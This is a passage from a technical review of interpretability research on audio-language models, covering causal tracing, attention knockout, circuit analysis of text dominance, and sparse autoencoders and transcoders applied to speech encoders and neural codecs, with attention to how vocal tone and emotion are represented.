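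Comparing a speech model with a separate program that reads only the words in a transcript can be misleading if the two use different language models. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* paired Whisper with the same language model that each speech model contains, because using a different one had made the two kinds of system look less alike than they were. Transcripts were surprisingly effective on the *Friends* emotion task. Whisper with Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.8%, compared with 39.8% for Ultravox and 43.6% for Qwen2-Audio, both of which received the audio.

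*Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026) uses two comparisons that keep the words the same and don't state the answer in the text. The first is accuracy on the original recording minus accuracy on synthetic readings of its transcript, one in a male voice and one in a female voice. The second is accuracy on the transcript and recording together minus accuracy on the transcript alone. Differences between synthetic and natural speech can distort the first comparison, and the way a model combines text with sound can distort the second. An advantage that appears in both is unlikely to come from either distortion alone.

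They tested 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro on tasks from six benchmarks. Attribute tasks cover properties of the whole recording, such as the speaker's emotion, and structure tasks cover patterns within it, such as which word the speaker stressed. The table gives accuracy in per cent, then two gains in percentage points. The first is the gain over the synthetic reading, and the second is the gain from adding the recording to the transcript.

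| Model | Attribute tasks | Gains | Structure tasks | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 open models | 46.7 | 9.8; 8.0 | 33.5 | 3.1; 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 56.7 | 18.3; 14.9 | 34.0 | 1.8; 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni after extra training | 69.5 | 30.3; 28.9 | 78.4 | 38.9; 46.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.3 | 27.7; 23.8 | 75.4 | 26.4; 22.6 |

Before the extra training, the recording gave Qwen2.5-Omni almost no advantage on structure tasks, although the information was available inside the model. When Peng and colleagues joined two utterances that differed in pitch, a probe at layer 2 identified the higher one with 88.0% accuracy. The model answered correctly 54.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because it was given the boundary between the two utterances and the model was not.

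The extra training tests more directly whether the model underuses vocal information. Peng and colleagues trained small adapters in layers 2–11, where many vocal properties became harder to read, on 219 hours of audio with questions about how it sounded. Accuracy on tasks that depend on the words stayed within one point of the original. On the 11 tasks they also probed, answer accuracy rose by 27.2 points on average, while probe accuracy at the last layer rose by 11.0 points. Better preservation of the vocal cues may explain some of the improvement, but the larger rise in answer accuracy suggests that the model also learned to use information it already had.

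The gain could also come from the model learning the question format. To check this, they switched the adapters on only at the text positions, which hold the question and answer, and recovered 27% of the gain on attribute tasks and 32% on structure tasks. Switching them on only at the audio positions recovered 68% and 33%. So for attributes such as emotion, most of the gain came from changing how the model processed the sound. For structure tasks, about a third of the gain required changes at both sets of positions.

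## Tracing how audio reaches the answer

Comparing a model's answers to a recording and to its transcript shows only whether the audio changes the answer. To find which layers and positions carry the change, causal tracing removes the audio from the input and then restores the model's original hidden states one part at a time. If restoring one part brings back the original answer, that part carries enough information from the audio to produce it. Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing in 2022 to study how GPT text models recall facts.

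### Restoring hidden states after silence

In *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion*, Chen and colleagues run a model three times on each question:

1. In the clean run, the model receives the recording and the question.
2. In the corrupted run, it receives the same question with silence of the same duration.
3. In the patched run, it receives silence again, but some of its hidden states are overwritten with those saved from the clean run.

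They then compute a recovery rate from the probability $P$ of the correct answer in each run:

$$RR = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose a model gives "angry" a probability of 0.80 with the recording, 0.20 with silence and 0.65 after the patch. The recovery rate is (0.65 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), or 75%.

Each patch covered one layer, at either all the text positions or a single one. The questions covered the same four properties as in *AudioLens* (the speaker's emotion, gender and language, and the animal in a recording), and the prompts again ended just before the answer.

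Recovery followed three patterns across the five models. In DeSTA2 and DeSTA2.5-Audio, it increased gradually and levelled off after about layer 15. In Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, it stayed near zero in the early layers and rose sharply somewhere between layers 18 and 31. In Mistral's Voxtral, recovery for emotion and gender peaked earlier than in the other models.

Only the depth at which recovery rises is informative, because the method fixes both ends of these curves. Before the first layer, the text positions contain the same typed words in both runs, so restoring them changes nothing and recovery is 0. After the last layer, the final position alone determines the answer, so restoring it gives a recovery of 1.

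This also weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that the model retrieves the relevant audio at the final position. Chen and colleagues infer this because recovery was highest there in all five models, but in the deepest layers it would be highest there no matter how the information arrived. Their finding about the answer options is more informative. Restoring the position of an option such as "male" in the middle layers sometimes recovered part of the answer, most clearly for animals in the Qwen models and for language in DeSTA and Voxtral.

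The late rise in the Qwen models means that the text positions receive usable audio information late. The early layers may still process the audio, because the audio positions pass through them too. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could save computation by treating the early layers of such models as text processors, but this looks risky for tone of voice. In Peng, Nuchged and Yao's training experiment on Qwen2.5-Omni, a later model, most of the improvement on attribute tasks came from changing layers 2–11 at the audio positions.

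The late rise may also help explain why models underuse the voice. Yang and colleagues found that vocal information in Qwen2.5-Omni was easiest to read at the audio positions in layers 0–6. If it fades from those positions before it moves to the text positions, some of it never reaches the answer. The two results come from different models, so testing this would require probing and tracing the same one.

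### What a silent baseline removes

Chen and colleagues defend silence as a neutral input that contains no information about the property being studied. But silence also removes the words, the speaker's identity, the background noise and any sign that someone is speaking. A patch can therefore score well by restoring something other than the tone.

Suppose a model gives "angry" a probability of 0.10 when it hears silence, 0.30 when it hears "I'm fine" said neutrally, and 0.70 when it hears the same words said angrily. With silence as the baseline, a patch that restored everything except the angry delivery would raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.30, a recovery rate of 33%. With the neutral recording as the baseline, the same patch would have a recovery rate of 0. Chen and colleagues' results for emotion therefore show where the model carries audio information that helps answer the question,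 but tone may travel elsewhere.

They left out every recording for which the model also answered correctly when given silence instead. If a model always answered "male" to silence, this would exclude every man's recording and leave only women's voices in the gender test. If a model labelled silence as sad, as the emotion classifier in Kuli's experiments did, the emotion test would contain no sad recordings.

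### Direct and indirect routes

A Transformer layer moves information between positions through attention, in which each position takes a weighted average of information from earlier ones. Researchers can trace how information reaches the final position with attention knockout, which sets chosen attention weights to zero. A drop in accuracy suggests that the model needed the blocked connection.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct or Mediated?*, blocked three connections in Audio-Flamingo-Next, MiMo-Audio, Step-Audio-R1 and Qwen3-Omni, five layers at a time: from the audio to the prompt, from the audio to the generated answer, and from the prompt to the answer. When the models transcribed speech, blocking the direct connection from audio to answer generally did the most damage. When they answered multiple-choice questions about audio, the two connections through the prompt generally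 mattered more. The relevant information apparently moves into the words of the question first, and from there to the answer in later layers.

This indirect route may be less reliable. When Zhang and colleagues joined two clips into one recording, word error rates rose by at most 1.3 percentage points, but Audio-Flamingo-Next's accuracy on questions about spoken command words fell from 96.7% for single clips to 43.7% for joined ones. Some of that drop is probably due to harder questions, because the model now had to say which word came first or which clip contained a given word. But linear probes on the prompt positions could still identify the command words with up to 80.5% accuracy, so those positions still held information about the words.

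Zhang and colleagues caution that blocking one connection also increases the weight of the others, so a small drop doesn't prove that a connection carries no information. Their questions concern words, music and sounds, and tone may take a different route. In the *AudioLens* experiments on older models, blocking the final position from the audio usually reduced accuracy on questions, including those about the speaker's gender and emotion. That suggests a direct route for at least some vocal properties.

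Attention weights are a poor substitute for such tests. Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, studied the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni as it answered questions about videos with sound. At layer 31, attention from the final position to the video rose sharply, but most of it went to a few "attention sinks", positions that attract a lot of attention without contributing useful information. Preventing the text positions from attending to audio or video from that layer onwards barely changed accuracy (42.2% before, 42.5% after).

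One of their tasks includes the question "Who speaks the most quietly overall?", which does concern delivery. But the answer options describe the speakers' appearance, such as "the man with glasses", and most of the information reached the answer through the video. The result therefore provides little evidence about how the model processes loudness.

### Attention heads that respond to audio

Each layer contains several attention heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights. Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026), in *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, looked for heads that specialise in audio in Qwen2-Audio and R1-AQA, a related model with further training on audio questions. Each model has 1,024 heads. Their method has five steps:

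1. For each head, measure the share of attention that the final prompt position gives to the audio.
2. On a calibration set of multiple-choice questions, correlate this share with whether the model answers correctly.
3. Keep the 20 heads with the strongest correlations, positive or negative.
4. Run each test question with the recording and again with silence of the same duration. In every layer that contains a selected head, subtract the silent run's hidden state at the final prompt position from the other run's.
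5. Average these differences, giving more weight to layers with more selected heads, and add a multiple of the result to the model's last hidden state.

In symbols, the edited state is

$$h^{*} = h_{\text{final}} + \beta \sum_{\ell} w_\ell \left(h_\ell^{\text{audio}} - h_\ell^{\text{silence}}\right),$$

where $w_\ell$ is the share of the selected heads that lie in layer $\ell$ and $\beta$ sets the strength. The edit exaggerates whatever difference the recording made.

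The table shows accuracy on the 1,000 questions of a standard test set from MMAU, a benchmark of speech, environmental sounds and music.

| Edit | Qwen2-Audio | R1-AQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.20% | 64.50% |
| Output of 20 random heads | 49.42% | 64.02% |
| Best single layer | 53.82% | 65.21% |
| Output of the 20 selected heads | 54.30% | 67.80% |
| Layers containing the selected heads | 57.25% | 69.40% |

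The best version uses the heads only to choose layers, and adds the difference in the whole hidden state. Choosing layers from 20 random heads improved both models by about 2 points, compared with 8.0 and 4.9 for the selected heads. The edit in the fourth row is better evidence that the heads themselves matter, because it adds only their outputs.

Step 2 could also select heads for the wrong reason. Qwen2-Audio correctly answered 55% of questions about environmental sounds and 42% of those about speech. A head that attends more to environmental sounds than to speech would therefore correlate with correct answers even if it contributed nothing to them.

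Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on speech questions rose to 56%, the largest gain of the three categories. Glazer and colleagues report speech as a single category, so the gain may come from questions about words rather than tone. Because the edit starts from silence, it amplifies words and tone together. It would presumably also amplify mistakes such as those in Li, Dong and Vesal's tests, where gpt-realtime tended to report pain when there was none.

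### When text and speech disagree

Many models follow written text when it contradicts a recording, a tendency called text dominance. Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, traced it in Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox. They changed an adjective, a negation, a number or a time expression in a sentence, then gave the model one version as text and the other as synthetic speech and made it choose between them. For example, the text might say that closed stations appear in normal font while the voice says "open stations".

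Qwen2-Audio followed the text in 70–71% of cases when the text came after the audio, but in only 47–50% when the text came first. Ultravox followed the text in 56–66% of cases across both orders.

Cho and colleagues then searched for a text circuit and an audio circuit. A circuit is a set of components that can perform a task largely on its own. The components here were attention heads and individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks (MLPs), which process each position separately. The researchers used pairs of inputs that differed only in the key fact. For audio, they kept only pairs of recordings that filled the same number of positions, which avoids the alignment problem.

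Patching every component separately would take too long, so they estimated its importance with gradients:

$$s(v) = \left(a_v^{\text{clean}} - a_v^{\text{cf}}\right)^{\top} \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \nabla_{a_v} G(\tilde e_k).$$

The first factor is the change in the output of component $v$ between the original and the counterfactual input. The second is the sensitivity of the answer score $G$ to that output, averaged over five inputs $\tilde e_k$ on the path between those two inputs. $G$ is the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. A component ranks high if its output changes and the answer depends on that change.

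To test a candidate circuit $c$, they kept its components as in the original run and replaced all the others with their values from the counterfactual run. Faithfulness measures how much of the original result survives:

$$\text{faithfulness}(c) = \frac{G_c - G_{\text{cf}}}{G_{\text{clean}} - G_{\text{cf}}}.$$

Cho and colleagues used the smallest circuits with a faithfulness above 0.8, which contained 20% of components in Qwen2-Audio and 10% in Ultravox. At the same size, the audio circuits were generally less faithful than the text circuits. They conclude that audio processing is spread over more components than text processing. If this also holds for tone, a search for a few "tone components" would miss much of what the model uses. Even Ultravox's 10% circuit includes too many neurons to examine one by one.

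In Qwen2-Audio, the two circuits shared almost no components at the positions that held the sentence, but overlapped heavily at the question and the answer. Swapping the circuits' components at those later positions also caused little loss. This is consistent with the model handling speech and text separately at first, then using shared components to answer.

Finally, Cho and colleagues disabled each circuit during a conflict by replacing its activations at the text or audio positions with average values. The table shows the share of answers that followed the audio, averaged over the four kinds of change.

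| Circuit disabled | Qwen2-Audio | Ultravox |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Text | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Audio | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Both | 0.49 | 0.40 |

The second row shows that usable audio information remains during a conflict. They interpret it as evidence that the text circuit actively suppresses the audio, but disabling that circuit also removes the competing evidence. A model with two options would then favour the audio even if the text had never suppressed it. When the audio comes first, later text can't alter the states at the audio positions, because each position draws only on earlier ones. Any competition must then take place at the text positions or the answer.

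Cho and colleagues also tried to strengthen the audio's influence by copying its hidden states from a late layer into an earlier one and running the model again. This "back-patching" raised the share of answers that followed the audio by 0.16, to 0.46, in Qwen2-Audio and by 0.07, to 0.48, in Ultravox. Random answers would give 0.50, but Qwen2-Audio's accuracy stayed at about 0.92 when speech and text agreed, so back-patching had not just made it guess. The gains were smaller with natural voices, at 0.13 for Qwen2-Audio and 0.02 for Ultravox.

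All of these conflicts concern words, and Cho and colleagues say they didn't examine emotion, prosody or speaker identity. Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues found that text can also outweigh a vocal property, the speaker's gender. But the circuit may be different for tone of voice, because a cheerful sentence in an angry voice doesn't contain a contradiction between words, as a written "open" and a spoken "closed" do.

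### When pictures override sound

Video can override sound in a similar way. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) replaced the soundtracks of videos with unrelated ones and asked Qwen2.5-Omni to describe what it saw and heard. Its score for describing the sound fell from 60% to 23%. Words decoded from the audio positions with the logit lens scored 61%, so the model still represented many of the sounds it failed to mention.

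They then blocked the generated words from attending to the video, nine layers at a time. Blocking the deepest layers improved the descriptions of sound by about half, almost to the level for videos with matching soundtracks, so the video had been interfering with the answer.

A difference in task is a more plausible explanation for the apparent integration in deep layers than attention sinks, which Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest as a possible cause. Attention sinks could explain high attention weights, but they don't easily explain why blocking the video improved the descriptions. Their study used multiple-choice questions, where the model can gather the evidence in the question and then output a letter. A description has many words, and the model may draw on the sound again for each one, as it seems to do when transcribing.

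The same difference could matter for tone of voice. A multiple-choice question about emotion might use the route through the prompt, while a free reply to an angry speaker might use the audio directly. Selvakumar and colleagues mainly studied non-speech sounds, so their results don't show whether this happens.

### Tracing emotion with matched speech

No study appears to have used matched recordings to trace tone through the layers of an audio-language model, starting from the audio positions. Peng and Nuchged come closest, but their main edits change the answer position, after the cue has already covered much of its route from the audio positions. The same edit at layer 1 had almost no effect, presumably because the cue hadn't yet reached the answer position.

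Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) provide a better example of the method in *Tracing a Sparse Emotion-Control Circuit in LLM-Based Text-to-Speech*. They studied IndexTTS2, a text-to-speech model that reads a text aloud in the emotion of a reference recording. They compared neutral and emotional readings of the same text in the same voice instead of using silence.

They first copied hidden states from the emotional run into the neutral one and found that the emotion entered through a block of 32 positions before the text. They then selected 23 to 27 attention heads and MLPs for each of anger, happiness and sadness, about 5% of those considered. This percentage isn't comparable with Cho and colleagues' figures, which are for individual neurons rather than whole MLPs.

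Du and colleagues scored each edit by how far it moved the last layer's average hidden state along the direction from neutral to emotional speech. On eight new pairs per emotion, copying the selected components' outputs into the neutral run restored 74–88% of the shift, compared with 28–42% for random sets of the same size. Thirteen components appeared in all three sets, but they carried different information for each emotion. Replacing their activations with those from another emotion reduced the intended shift in 47 of 48 cases.

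The edits also raised pitch by 2.8 semitones for anger and 3.6 for happiness, and lowered it by 1.0 for sadness. When Du and colleagues instead pushed the last layer directly along the emotional direction, at least as far, pitch changed only 17–27% as much. An internal score can therefore overstate an edit's effect on the voice.

The study used one voice and one reference recording per emotion, so some components may respond to that recording's particular pitch or loudness. IndexTTS2 is also easier to trace than an audio-language model, because the emotion enters through a block of positions separate from the words. In Qwen2-Audio, the same positions carry both the words and the tone, so the alignment problem returns. Selecting recordings with equal numbers of positions, as Cho and colleagues did, would help, but it wouldn't line up the syllables.

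## Splitting hidden states into sparse features

Activation patching can show which layers and positions carry an emotion, but the hidden states there also encode the words, the speaker and the background noise. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to separate this mixture into individual features, ideally including one for anger.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the hidden states of a model they leave unchanged. For a hidden state $x$, it computes

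$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j.$$

Each number $f_j$ is the activation of one feature, and $d_j$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is that feature's direction. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2$.

The function $\sigma$ sets most activations to zero. Without this limit, an SAE with more features than $x$ has coordinates could copy $x$. One option is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, combined with a penalty $\lambda\sum_j |f_j|$ on the total activation. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across $n$ hidden states, so a complicated sound can use more than $k$ features and a pause can use fewer.

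The earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees in a plane shows how this can undo superposition. If the first feature is active with strength 2, the hidden state is $2d_1$, and the readings along the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ keeps the 2, discards the two −1 readings caused by interference, and reconstructs the state exactly. A real SAE must learn the directions from data, and the reconstruction error doesn't depend on whether a person would recognise them.

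### What happens to a cue that lasts a whole sentence

Anyone training an SAE has to choose a layer, how many features to learn, how many can be active at once, and whether to train on individual frames or an average over the recording. These choices affect slow and brief cues differently.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hidden state for each 20-millisecond frame of an angry sentence has two perpendicular parts, one of length 3 for the speech sound and one of length 0.5 for the anger. Leaving out the speech sound adds 9 to the squared error, and leaving out the anger adds 0.25. If only one feature can be active per frame ($k = 1$), the SAE will drop the anger in every frame, even though the anger lasts the whole sentence and each speech sound lasts only a few frames. With a larger $k$, the SAE can represent both.

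Adding more features can make tone even harder to isolate. With 40 speech sounds and two tones, calm and angry, an SAE could learn one feature for each sound and one for anger, so that an angry frame activates two features. It could also learn 80 features, one for each combination of sound and tone, such as "angry ah" and "calm ah", and get the same reconstruction with one active feature per frame. A wide SAE with few active features favours the second solution, which splits anger across 40 features.

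Averaging hidden states over time makes a constant cue stand out more. A two-second sentence has about 20 speech sounds. If their contributions to the hidden state are unrelated, averaging shrinks the speech-sound part from 3 to about $3/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.67$, while the anger stays at 0.5. An SAE is then more likely to give the anger its own feature. But averaging loses the order of sounds, as it does for probes, and leaves much less training data. 2,800 hours of audio contain about 500 million frames but only about a million ten-second recordings.

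The best layer for training an SAE depends on the model, so a quick round of probing beforehand is worthwhile. Mariotte, Lebourdais and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable*, probed four audio models for ten singing techniques before choosing where to train their SAEs. In the speech model WavLM, accuracy fell from 72.5% at layer 1 to 55.0% at layer 12. In Whisper-large, by contrast, speaking style was easiest to read in the late layers. *Listening at the Right Layer*, which covers several families of audio encoder, reports that using the final layer lowered scores by at least 10 points in about half of the combinations of encoder and task. Most audio SAEs are trained on encoders or codecs, but Faisal and colleagues train theirs on language-model layers.

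### Features in Whisper and HuBERT

The most detailed study of speech encoders is *AudioSAE*, from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs on every encoder layer of Whisper-small and HuBERT-base. HuBERT learns from speech without transcripts, by predicting labels for masked stretches of sound. Both models have hidden states of 768 numbers. Each SAE had eight times as many features (6,144), of which an average of 50 (0.8%) were active per frame.

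Each SAE received about 2,800 hours of frames, individually and in random order. About 40% of the frames came from speech, 45% from music and 15% from other sounds. Training on speech alone would probably have produced more features for fine differences between voices.

An SAE starts from random weights, so a different random seed could produce different features. To check, Aparin and colleagues trained a second SAE on the same HuBERT states. They counted two features as matching if both were active in more than half of the frames where at least one was active. Two features that are each active in 100 frames would have to overlap in at least 67. The table shows the proportion of the 6,144 features that had a match on read speech.

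| Comparison | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, two random seeds | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| HuBERT and Whisper | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

Aparin and colleagues say of the first row that over half of the features are stable, but this holds only for layers 10 and 12. Even at layer 12, the figure falls to 37% on music and 30% on environmental sounds. The 7% at layer 1 is a particular problem for tone of voice. Mariotte and colleagues found that the early layers of HuBERT and WavLM were the best source of information about pitch, so a feature that responds to pitch in one SAE may have no counterpart in another.

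Almost no features matched between HuBERT and Whisper. Timing may be part of the reason, since a brief feature can fail the test if it becomes active one frame later in the other model. Still, a researcher who finds an anger feature in HuBERT shouldn't expect to find the same one in Whisper.

### Erasing an accent or a vowel

Aparin and colleagues also tested how widely each SAE spreads information about a property. They ranked the features by how well each separated the categories, removed the highest-ranked ones, and trained a new classifier on the rest to see whether the remaining features still held the information.

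To erase five English accents, they had to remove about 2,000 of the 6,144 features, roughly a third. To erase the spoken letter "A" from HuBERT's last layer, they had to remove 1,152 features, or 19%. The classifier could still recognise the other vowels until they had removed more than 27%, so the features for "A" were at least partly separate from theirs. They note that in text models, removing tens of features can be enough to erase concepts such as gender or occupation.

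Detecting a property takes far fewer features than erasing it. One or two features were enough to recognise a vowel with high accuracy, and 10 to 150 captured most of the information needed for two-way tasks such as identifying the speaker's gender.

Both results can be true if many features each carry a little information about the property. Suppose 1,000 features each separate two accents by only 0.1 standard deviations. A classifier using one of them would be correct about 52% of the time. If the features' errors are independent, a classifier using all of them separates the accents by $0.1 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 3.2$ standard deviations and is correct about 94% of the time. Removing 100 features leaves a separation of 3.0, and accuracy hardly changes. A count of the features needed for erasure therefore includes every feature that a classifier could use to detect the accent, even those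 that respond to it only weakly.

The number of features that must be removed to erase a vowel also depends on the classifier. When Aparin and colleagues used standard regularisation, which discourages large weights, removing 160 to 400 was enough. They prefer the classifier without regularisation because it can exploit any information that remains. However, they had more features than training recordings, and they report that this classifier was numerically unstable. The same five speakers also appeared in the training and test sets, so the classifier could have learned how each of them says "A".

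The comparison with text would be fair only if the text studies had also retrained an unregularised classifier after each removal. The evidence shows that information about a vowel is spread well beyond the features that best detect it, but the difference of 20 times or more between speech and text may be due in large part to the method.

The features can still be useful for controlling a model. Adjusting 100 of them reduced Whisper's false detections of speech in non-speech recordings from 37% to 11%, while its word error rate rose from 5.1% to 5.5%.

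### Transcoders and the limits of accurate prediction

An SAE describes one layer at a time, so it doesn't show how a feature in one layer affects the next. A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE but predicts the output of a computation from its input. For an input $x$ and output $y$, it minimises

$$\big\lVert y - \big(W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}\big)\big\rVert^2,$$

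again with a limit on the number of active features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders on the feed-forward blocks of text models, where circuits of ordinary neurons become too large to follow.

Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, in *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, trained SAEs and transcoders on seven audio encoders. They measured the transcoders' accuracy as

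$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \hat y_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \bar y\rVert^2},$$

the share of the variation in the next layer that the transcoder explains. The best transcoders reached 0.998. Yet in Whisper-S, a small version of Whisper, no route between layers was specific to a single class of sound. Across all the layer transitions, the correlation between $R^2$ and how class-specific the features were was only 0.123, so $R^2$ accounts for about 1.5% of the differences in specificity.

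A very high $R^2$ may be easy to reach here. Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so consecutive layers are often similar. If the added part were unrelated to the input and made up 1% of the output's variation, copying the input unchanged would score 0.99. An $R^2$ of 0.998 also leaves 0.2% of the variation unexplained, which could include a weak vocal cue.

The encoders differed greatly in how they represented the evidence for a label. In CLAP-HTSAT, an encoder trained to match recordings with written descriptions, the evidence was held in an average of about eight SAE features. Speech encoders spread it over more features, which were also more polysemantic. The difference might come from the training or from the labels, since a label such as "siren" may be easier to capture in a few features than one such as "sad".

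Batra and colleagues also distorted the recordings. The hidden state of Whisper-S kept nearly the same direction, but the sparse features that mattered to the classifier stopped responding, and Whisper-S's score fell more than any other encoder's. A feature found in clean studio speech may therefore disappear in a noisy phone call, even when the direction of the whole hidden state barely changes.

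### Speaker embeddings and singing

Results from SAEs trained on whole recordings are more encouraging for some properties. In *Sparse Autoencoder Insights on Voice Embeddings*, Pluth, Zhou and Gurbani (2025) studied TitaNet, a speaker-recognition network that summarises four to eight seconds of speech as 192 numbers. They trained on 1.1 million of these summaries, from about 29,000 speakers in calls to a customer-support centre.

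With 200 features, 20 of them active, one feature identified Spanish speech. When it was active, the speech was Spanish 99.2% of the time, and it was active for 95.5% of the Spanish recordings. Most of its false positives seemed to be native Spanish speakers speaking English, so the feature may partly represent an accent.

When Pluth and colleagues widened the SAE to 300 features, the Spanish feature split into one for men and one for women. Anger could split into many features in the same way. Pluth and colleagues also found no feature for English, the majority language in the training data, and suggest that the SAE treats it as the default. Neutral speech might likewise have no feature if most of the training data is neutral.

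They found no clear features for pitch, loudness, speaking rate or emotion. They suspect this is because these properties vary continuously, whereas a recording is usually either in Spanish or not.

Mariotte and colleagues have some evidence for this explanation. They trained SAEs with 2,048 features on time-averaged hidden states computed from VocalSet, which contains recordings of 20 professional singers. They predicted 88 acoustic measurements from the features and gave each measurement a completeness score, which is high when a few features are enough to predict the measurement. Measurements with higher entropy, meaning more varied and less predictable values, had lower completeness.

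The measurements were no easier to predict from the SAE features than from the original hidden states, but predicting them took fewer dimensions. Part of this gain may be an artefact of the usual completeness formula, which divides by the logarithm of the number of available dimensions. A measurement spread evenly over ten dimensions would score 0.65 among the original 768 and 0.70 among the SAE's 2,048.

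### Accent, age and gender in neural codecs

Codecs matter for speech-to-speech models such as Moshi, whose language model receives the user's voice only through its codec, Mimi. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined Mimi and three other codecs in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*. They averaged each recording's codec vectors over time, trained TopK SAEs on the averages, and used the sparse features to tell American from British accents.

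They then tested which features were active separately from how strongly they were active. One classifier received only a 1 or 0 for each feature, and another received only the activation strengths, sorted by size, without the features they belonged to. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for SAEs with ten times as many features as the codec vector has numbers. The last three columns show the change in points relative to the original vector.

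| Codec | Active features | F1 from original vector | All sparse information | Which features only | Strengths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec (6 kbps) | 7 | 80.2 | −20.4 | −38.9 | −25.6 |
| DAC | 52 | 79.7 | −3.4 | −9.9 | −4.8 |
| Mimi | 26 | 88.8 | −7.7 | −8.6 | −24.7 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 52 | 92.4 | −5.8 | −6.8 | −23.6 |

Mimi and SpeechTokenizer were trained partly to imitate speech models, and in both, accent showed mainly in which features were active. In EnCodec and DAC, which were trained only to reproduce the sound, accent showed mainly in how strongly features were active. Looking for a feature that switches on for British speakers could therefore work in Mimi and fail in DAC.

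Wang, Feng and colleagues treat a small loss as a sign of interpretability, but it shows only that the sparse features preserve information about accent, which polysemantic features could also do. The comparison also puts EnCodec at a disadvantage. Its vectors have only 128 numbers, and because the number of active features scales with the size of the vector, its SAE could use just seven. This can't fully explain EnCodec's loss, since a version at a quarter of the bitrate, also with seven features, lost only 9.7 points. Aparin and colleagues also had trouble with EnCodec and left it out because their SAE didn't find a sufficiently sparse representation.

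In a follow-up, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on individual frames of five codecs and edited the features to change the voice. For each trait, they selected 30 features more often active in one group of speakers and 30 more often active in the other. In all five codecs, setting these features to zero sharply lowered the probability that a separate classifier called a woman's voice female. Making young voices sound old was harder. The largest change raised the average predicted age to 52, compared with more than 60 for real older speakers.

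Editing random features in Mimi had smaller effects, so the selection found relevant ones. However, editing the selected features generally increased word errors and reduced sound quality, which suggests that they also contain information about the words. The groups had different speakers saying different things, so some of the features may reflect wording or recording conditions instead of the trait.

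Work on music suggests that voice quality will be the hardest acoustic cue to recover from codecs. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) predicted acoustic properties from the SAE features of three audio compression models. They identified pitch with 75–87% accuracy among 66 levels, but timbre with only 17–46% among 20 levels. The same weakness in speech would be a serious problem for finding emotion features, since most of the useful measurements in Banse and Scherer's study concerned voice quality.

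### Why vocal information is spread over many features

The best-supported explanation is that speech is redundant. An accent affects vowels, consonants, rhythm and melody, so removing the features for one of these leaves the others. The erasure tests are consistent with this, since even a vowel that one or two features can detect leaves traces in hundreds more. The more spread-out audio circuits that Cho and colleagues found in language models are also consistent with it.

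There is less evidence that cutting speech into short frames is the cause. Testing this would require training SAEs on frames and on averages from the same layer and recordings, then counting how many features it takes to represent each cue. No such comparison appears to exist. Of the two codec studies, the first used averages and the second used frames, but they measured different outcomes.

Short frames can't be the whole explanation, because vowels last only a few frames and are also spread across many features. Whispering can last a whole sentence, yet Aparin and colleagues found single HuBERT features that track it moderately well. Whether a cue is audible within one frame may matter more than how long it lasts. Every frame of a whisper sounds whispered, but a slow tempo can only be heard across several frames.

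The reconstruction loss does not measure meaning. In *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Parra (2025) trained an SAE on HuBERT and found that a small set of high-variance features consistently matched phonetic events. We would expect this from a loss that rewards explaining the largest variations first.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs with versions in which some components stayed at random values. The partly random versions scored nearly as well on reconstruction (0.79 against 0.85), interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). None of the audio studies described here reports this baseline, so part of their success might not depend on learning the right features. Text SAEs use the same loss, so the loss alone can't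 explain why speech features would be more spread out than text features. It would have to combine with something specific to speech, such as vocal cues being small compared with the differences between speech sounds.

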